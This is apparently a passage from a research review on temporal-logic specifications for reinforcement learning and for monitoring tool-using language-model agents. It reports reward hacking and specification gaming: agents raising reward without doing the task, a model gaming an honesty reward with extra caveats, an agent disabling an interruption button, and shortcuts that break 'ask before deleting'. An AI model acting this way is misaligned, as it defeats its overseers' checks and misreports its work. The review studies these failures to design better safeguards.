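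*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which rewrites a specification when an agent fails to learn it. In one example, the agent must cross nine rooms through a middle region, part of which is a trap with no way out. AutoSpec collects sample runs, finds where they fail, and excludes the trap from that region. It can also add waypoints or alternative routes. With the refined specification, the agent learned a policy with a higher satisfaction probability. AutoSpec also made some tasks learnable that existing methods could not handle.

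Every trace that satisfies a refined specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec never loosens the task. But it refines a specification only when the agent's probability of satisfying it is too low. An agent that games its specification satisfies it with high probability, so AutoSpec would not refine that specification.

Other methods infer the formula from a person's judgments. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a list of all candidate formulas up to a certain size. The program picks two candidates and constructs a trace that only one of them accepts. A person then judges whether the trace is acceptable, which eliminates at least one candidate. In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all the candidates. With up to 5.1 million candidates and ten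 initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when traces could be arbitrary and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a given environment. Correct hints in plain language reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

A simulated teacher that never made a mistake gave all the answers in these tests. A single wrong answer would eliminate the right formula. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, by Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, allows for a teacher who gives the same wrong answer every time the program repeats a question, but assumes the teacher can supply valid counterexamples to a wrong hypothesis.

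*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) tolerates errors differently, by looking for the smallest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen share of the demonstrations. This can discard rare but important cases. If 10 of 1,000 demonstrations show accidents and the threshold is 2%, a short formula that misclassifies all 10 can still be accepted.

In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) worked with people who knew essentially no LTL. A language model proposes several formulas for an English sentence, and the person classifies traces until one formula is left. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", two candidates are r ∧ F G ¬r and ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r). A trace where the light is on for the first two steps and off from then on satisfies only the first formula, and a person can see without knowing LTL that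 this trace doesn't fit the sentence. In three tasks with nine, seven and three candidates, participants classified a median of 13, 10 and 8 traces, respectively.

Each of these methods takes something for granted, as does model checking of the learned policy.

| Method | What it assumes to be correct | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | The labels, the model and the list of clauses | A clause that nobody wrote |
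| AutoSpec | The original specification | A loophole that makes the task easy |
| Learning by queries | Every answer, the list of propositions and the limit on formula size | A side effect with no proposition |
| Learning from imperfect demonstrations | All but a small share of the labels | A rare accident |
| Model checking of the policy | The formula, the labels and the model | A policy that satisfies the wrong formula |

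In learning by queries, for example, if *button* isn't among the propositions, none of the traces the program constructs can include the interruption button, so the person never gets the chance to object.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of formal specification can reply that people can examine a formula before any agent trains on it. A designer can test it on invented traces, or use a program to check whether it is equivalent to another formula and, if not, find a trace on which they differ. A scalar reward is harder to examine this way because the behaviour it favours also depends on the discount and the environment. A repaired clause also carries over to new environments. G ¬unsafe rules out driving through the forklifts on every floor plan, while a penalty of 2 worked on only some.

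Some evidence supports this reply. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using a program called STL Debugger to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The program shows example behaviours that satisfy a formula, so users can notice where it differs from what they meant and revise it. The team found this useful even though its members had backgrounds in logic. In Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' study, judging a trace was the easiest of the three tasks, with error rates between 2% and 8% among trained students and symposium respondents. People therefore seem better at checking a formula against examples than at reading or writing one, so a review built on examples is more likely to work than one that relies on reading.

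The reply is much weaker for labels. A designer who invents a trace can stipulate that the robot has delivered a parcel, but in the warehouse a sensor has to detect the delivery. The designer may not learn how the sensor can be fooled until the agent has found a way.

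## How well does the approach work on large problems?

Hahn and colleagues' first tests used models with at most 122 states, few enough to store the Q-values in a table and check the results exactly afterwards. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and researchers use neural networks instead of tables. For language-model agents, which act by writing text and calling software tools, it is also often unclear which facts a formula about them could refer to.

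### Why size is a problem

In the worst case, limit-deterministic automata can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026, *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*). A formula of size n can then need on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Experiments have used far smaller automata. The one for Bozkurt and colleagues' baby-monitoring robot had 47 states, and the software never has to build the whole product. But the experiments may have stayed small because larger ones were impractical. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) states that generating automata takes a lot of computation and that practical examples are typically simple, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle.

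A learner rewarded only at acceptance also gets very little early feedback. If a task has three stages and random exploration completes each with probability 1%, only one run in a million earns any reward. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measured the effect on a slippery 10 × 10 grid, where the agent had to visit three goals in order. With a potential-based reward for progress through the automaton, the agent satisfied the formula with probability 99.8% after 75 training episodes. Without that reward, the probability was 5.7%, and the agent needed 175 episodes to converge.

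Labels are easy to get in a simulator, where the software can read the true state, but a physical robot has to infer them from its sensors.

The theory also changes when there are infinitely many states, because the threshold for ζ in the sink method relies on a gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities. With continuous states, policies can have satisfaction probabilities arbitrarily close to the best one without reaching it, in which case there is no gap and therefore no threshold.

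### Rewarding progress around a cycle

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the sparse signal for agents that have both a specification and an ordinary reward. Its method, CyclER, first lists the automaton's paths from the start to an accepting state and its cycles from one accepting state to the next. After an episode, it calculates a reward for each path or cycle, giving 1/k for each transition the agent completed out of k, and uses the highest reward.

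Suppose the agent has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one, and an episode ends after it has visited red and green. A reward given only for acceptance would be 0. CyclER finds a path with three transitions, of which the agent has completed two, and gives a reward of 2/3. It rewards each transition only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, so the agent can't collect partial credit by moving back and forth between two regions, as the boat did with its targets.

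Shah and colleagues tested CyclER on a flat plane with coloured regions and on two simulated robots, one that moves between zones and one that presses buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The ordinary reward was largely unrelated to the specification, so an agent could earn it while ignoring the task. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run.

| Reward for the specification | Flat plane | Zones | Buttons |
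|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Acceptance only (LCER) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance only, with no ordinary reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Robustness score (TLTL) | – | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness score (BHNR) | – | 0 | 0 |

On the flat plane, the agent with the acceptance-only reward never completed the task, although it earned an average of 103 points of ordinary reward, compared with 45 for CyclER. The agents trained on robustness scores raised those scores without getting any closer to acceptance.

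The total reward is the ordinary reward plus λ times the specification reward. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes every reward-maximising policy nearly optimal for the specification, provided that there is a gap ε between the best value and the next. The condition is

λ > (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)).

Like the prize f in Hahn and colleagues' ω-regular reward machines, λ has to exceed a threshold that depends on an unknown gap, so Shah and colleagues tuned it by trial and error. On the flat plane, increasing λ from 100 to 300 raised the agent's accepting visits from zero to two per run but lowered its ordinary reward from 63 to 37.

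### Treating hazards as a constraint

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses the automaton to determine what the agent must avoid at each stage and which goals would advance the task. The constraints come from transitions into states from which acceptance is impossible, and the goals come from the remaining transitions. The agent observes its current goals, so it can use hindsight experience replay, which also learns from failed attempts.

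One network then estimates the future reward, and another estimates the worst safety value the agent will encounter from now on. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those that the safety network rates as safe. Predicting whether anything will ever go wrong is easier than predicting a discounted sum of penalties, and it removes the need to choose how to weigh hazards against goals.

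The tests used a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with 5 million steps of training. One of the two rival methods learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. The other uses a reward machine with shaped rewards and ends the run when a violation occurs. These are the success rates for the four-legged robot.

| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Separate policies with a penalty | Reward machine |
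|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| One goal, never entering an unsafe region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Looping between two goals, never entering an unsafe region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

The method's advantage is largest on tasks with hazards. Without hazards, it can do worse than separate policies. With the moving point, it reached two goals in order in 83.8% of runs, compared with 98.8% for the separate policies. The method relies on two main components, hindsight replay and a worst-case safety value. Without hindsight replay, average success on all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the worst-case safety value with a sum of costs reduced average success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%.

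Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then ran it on a physical arm, in a cabinet with exactly the same geometry as the simulated one.

With finitely many states, the method provably converges to the safe policy with the highest discounted reward. But because of the discounting, this policy may not have the highest satisfaction probability. The method also needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, which rules out tasks such as F G base.

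### Formulas the agent has never seen

CyclER and Automaton Constrained Q-Learning learn one formula at a time, so a new task requires new training. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a single agent that can attempt formulas it has never seen. During training, the agent practises random sequences of instructions of the form "reach this while avoiding that". It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid.

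The software builds the automaton from the user's formula, finds the routes to an accepting cycle, and turns each route into a sequence of this kind. The agent uses its value estimates to judge which sequence it is most likely to complete. If the task is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and blue lies in front of green, the agent can head for yellow from the start.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on a 7 × 7 grid of letters, a robot among coloured zones and a two-dimensional plane with overlapping regions. Across 16 complicated tasks that end, its success rate ranged from 86% to 100%. GCRL-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time, ranged from 0% to 100%. LTL2Action, which feeds the formula's syntax to a neural network, ranged from 7% to 100%. On one task in the letter grid, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL both always succeeded, but DeepLTL took an average of 9.5 steps and GCRL-LTL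 took 25.6. On six endless tasks, DeepLTL made 1.3 to 2.6 times as many visits to accepting states as GCRL-LTL.

Jackermeier and Abate gain this speed by discounting every step, and they acknowledge that the best policy under their objective may therefore not have the highest satisfaction probability. Such an agent would take the steep ramp rather than keep pushing the jammed door. Discounting only at accepting visits would keep a bound on the lost satisfaction probability, but the agent would then earn no more for reaching accepting states sooner.

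DeepLTL represents each condition by listing every set of true propositions that satisfies it. With four propositions, "a but not c" covers four sets, and with ten it covers 256. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) instead give the network the short formula a ∧ ¬c and a mechanism for taking later subgoals into account. They trained agents in a simulated warehouse with crates and vases on combinations of at most two propositions, then tested them on combinations of three. The new method succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%.

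Looking ahead also helped in another environment, where entering a purple zone made all the green zones disappear. On the three tasks where this mattered most, the new method succeeded in 92% to 94% of runs, DeepLTL in 78% to 89%, and GenZ-LTL, which considers one subgoal at a time, in 49% to 65%. On one warehouse task, however, the new method succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 93% for a variant of GenZ-LTL. All these agents received true labels from the simulator, which Jackermeier and colleagues list as a limitation.

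### Learning a substitute for the automaton

Brozovich and colleagues' Actor-Predictor method uses two networks and no automaton. The predictor takes the run so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification at some later step. The actor chooses actions using the current observation and the predictor's internal features. The predictor learns from finished runs, so a program still has to check whether each run met the specification.

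The idea is that progress changes the chance of success. For example, a robot with one region left to visit is more likely to finish than one with three left. Brozovich and colleagues prove that the prediction identifies the automaton's state if the predictor's error is at most ε and the success probabilities of different automaton states at the same position differ by more than 4ε. In that case, some policy that uses only the observation and the learned features is optimal, though training may not find it.

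This condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose a robot has to visit A and B and is midway between them. If it moves at random and is equally likely to go either way, its chance of finishing is the same whether it has visited only A or only B, but it should go to B next in the first case and to A in the second. In the experiments, the features held more information than this probability alone. A linear classifier recovered the automaton's state from them with at least 99.5% accuracy on two tasks for a four-legged robot and 94% on a counting task.

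For the four-legged robot, one specification required repeated visits to two landmarks, a response to a third, and no contact with a forbidden landmark or a second robot. Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, but learned the slowest. The other two methods had access to the automaton's state.

In the counting task, an agent on a grid had to run one errand n times and then another n times, with a higher reward for larger n. No finite automaton can handle every n, so CyclER used one that capped n at 15. It had 137 states, which matches one for each possible pair of counts plus one for failure. By the same count, a cap of 100 would require 5,152 states.

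Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and n = 1 in the fifth. CyclER reached n = 2, and GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others in its group, reached n = 1. But Actor-Predictor also used a setting that the GRPO baseline lacked, which gives far more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. Without that setting, Actor-Predictor also stopped at n = 1, so the predictor alone doesn't explain the difference.

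### Finite runs as a stand-in for endless ones

The deep-learning experiments all count events in runs of limited length. They do not compute the exact probability that a policy satisfies an endless task, as Mungojerrie's model checker could.

| Method | What the theory still promises | What the experiments count on endless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CyclER | The best-scoring policy is nearly optimal for the specification, if λ exceeds an unknown threshold | Accepting visits per run |
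| Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | With finitely many states, convergence to the highest discounted reward among safe policies | Runs of 1,000 steps with at least one full loop and no violation |
| DeepLTL | Nothing about the highest satisfaction probability, under the objective it uses | Accepting visits per episode |
| Structured formulas | No bound for unseen formulas | Accepting visits in 1,000 steps |
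| Actor-Predictor | An optimal policy exists over the learned features, if the predictor can tell all automaton states apart | Reward for completions in episodes of 135 to 150 seconds |

The average number of visits is a poor substitute for satisfaction probability, because many visits in some runs can make up for none in others. Evaluating by average visits repeats the mistake that Hahn and colleagues' second counterexample shows in the reward.

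Finite runs also provide little evidence about rare accidents. If a policy completes 16 test episodes of 1,000 steps without a violation, an accident risk of about 1 in 5,300 per step is still consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. If the risk stayed at that level, the probability of satisfying G ¬unsafe over an endless run would be 0. The experiments do show that agents can learn long, ordered tasks in continuous environments, which is often what a user needs.

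### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent that uses tools leaves a log of its calls, such as searches, file edits and messages. The log is a finite trace, so temporal logic is well suited to describing it. Most work so far checks these calls rather than changing how the agent is trained.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks each proposed tool call with a logic solver before the agent makes it. The paper proves that if the log satisfied the specification before a call, it still does afterwards. If the system finds no permitted call after a set number of attempts, it returns an error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is useful, since an agent that only returned errors would break no rule about its tool calls.

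*MENTOR* (2026) also enforces obligations. Its rules govern the order of tool calls and the values an agent may pass, and the agent can't declare the task finished while required steps are missing. When it blocks a call, it returns feedback on which step has to come first or how to correct the values. Some tools return prose, so a second language model translates their output into labels. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

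In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use the same rules as a check and as a training reward. A typical rule is G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a log satisfies, from 0 to 1. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks that needed 2 to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools.

Enforcing the rules during a run helped some models and hurt others. One setting blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five models, for example from 0.79 to 0.96 for Gemma-4-31B, and fell slightly for the other two. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven models because they could no longer recover. Both settings could enforce only safety rules, and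 the other rules could be checked only at the end of the run.

Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correct answer, and a quarter for similarity to a model solution.

| Test set | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of procedure absent from training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
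| Familiar procedures with renamed tools | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The gains are large, but the comparison is with the untrained model, not one trained on correct answers alone, so it can't show how much the temporal rules contributed. The experiment also used only one small model and artificial tools, so it is weak evidence for using such rules as a training reward.

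The score also lets a gain on one requirement offset a violation of another again. Suppose "ask before deleting" carries 5% of the total weight, so breaking it lowers the training reward by 0.025. If a shortcut that breaks the rule turns a wrong answer into a correct one, the correct answer raises the reward by 0.225, because a well-formatted wrong answer still earns a tenth of the credit for the answer. The shortcut therefore increases the total reward unless it loses enough elsewhere to cancel the gain. A designer who wants the rule to be strict has to remove it from the sum and enforce it as a constraint.

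### Which requirements have a natural label?

"Asked before deleting" is easy to write because both events can appear in the log. For every file x, the rule is

¬delete(x) W approved(x),

where W is the weak form of "until", so the rule also holds if nobody ever approves or deletes anything. The label *delete* is reliable if every deletion goes through one tool. If the agent can also run scripts, it may delete a file in a way that the label misses. The approval has to name the file, because "yes, tidy up" leaves room for argument.

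Other requirements fit the log less well.

| Requirement | What the label has to detect | Does the log contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests before submitting | A test run and a submission | Yes |
| Asked before deleting | A deletion and an approval of that file | Yes, if the agent has no other way to delete |
| Named only files it had seen | File names in the answer and in earlier tool results | Mostly |
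| Didn't weaken the tests to pass them | An edit to a test and whether it was legitimate | Only the edit |
| Was honest | Whether the agent's statements matched what it took to be true | No |

No event directly shows that an answer is honest, but a designer can use a narrower rule. Elkoussy and Perez tried one that required every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A refusal contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. When they told models to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose, but most of the increase came from refusals. With Gemma-4-31B, correct answers that satisfied the rule rose from 0% to 3.4% of the total, and incorrect ones from 1.6% to 9.7%. Another language model, used as a judge, rated only 6.4% of all answers as fully supported, while 20.9% satisfied the rule.

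The designer could instead ask a language model to label each statement as honest or dishonest. The formula G honest would then be exact, but all the difficulty would lie in labelling the statements correctly. If the training reward also depended on the labels, the agent could learn to satisfy the labeller, much as Anthropic's model gamed its honesty reward by adding extra caveats.

### Is hacking rarer under a specification?

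None of these experiments compares how often agents hack a hand-written reward with how often they hack a specification for the same task. Shah and colleagues' results come closest, since several of their agents raised their training reward without ever completing the task. But those rewards also came from a temporal-logic specification, so the results only compare ways of translating a formula into a reward.

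Manganaris and colleagues' results favour a constraint over a penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step. However, the two methods also differ in how they learn to reach goals, and a failed run may reflect poor learning instead of hacking. The contrast between formulas and ordinary rewards is sharpest in Bacchiani's gridworld, where a formula stopped agents from pressing a button that disabled the interruption. But the formula included information about the button that the ordinary reward lacked. A designer who knew about the button could have added a penalty for pressing it.

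A fairer test would give two groups of designers the same task description and the same amount of time, and have one group write rewards and the other write formulas. Judges who had not seen the rewards or formulas could then count how often the trained agents scored well without doing the task.
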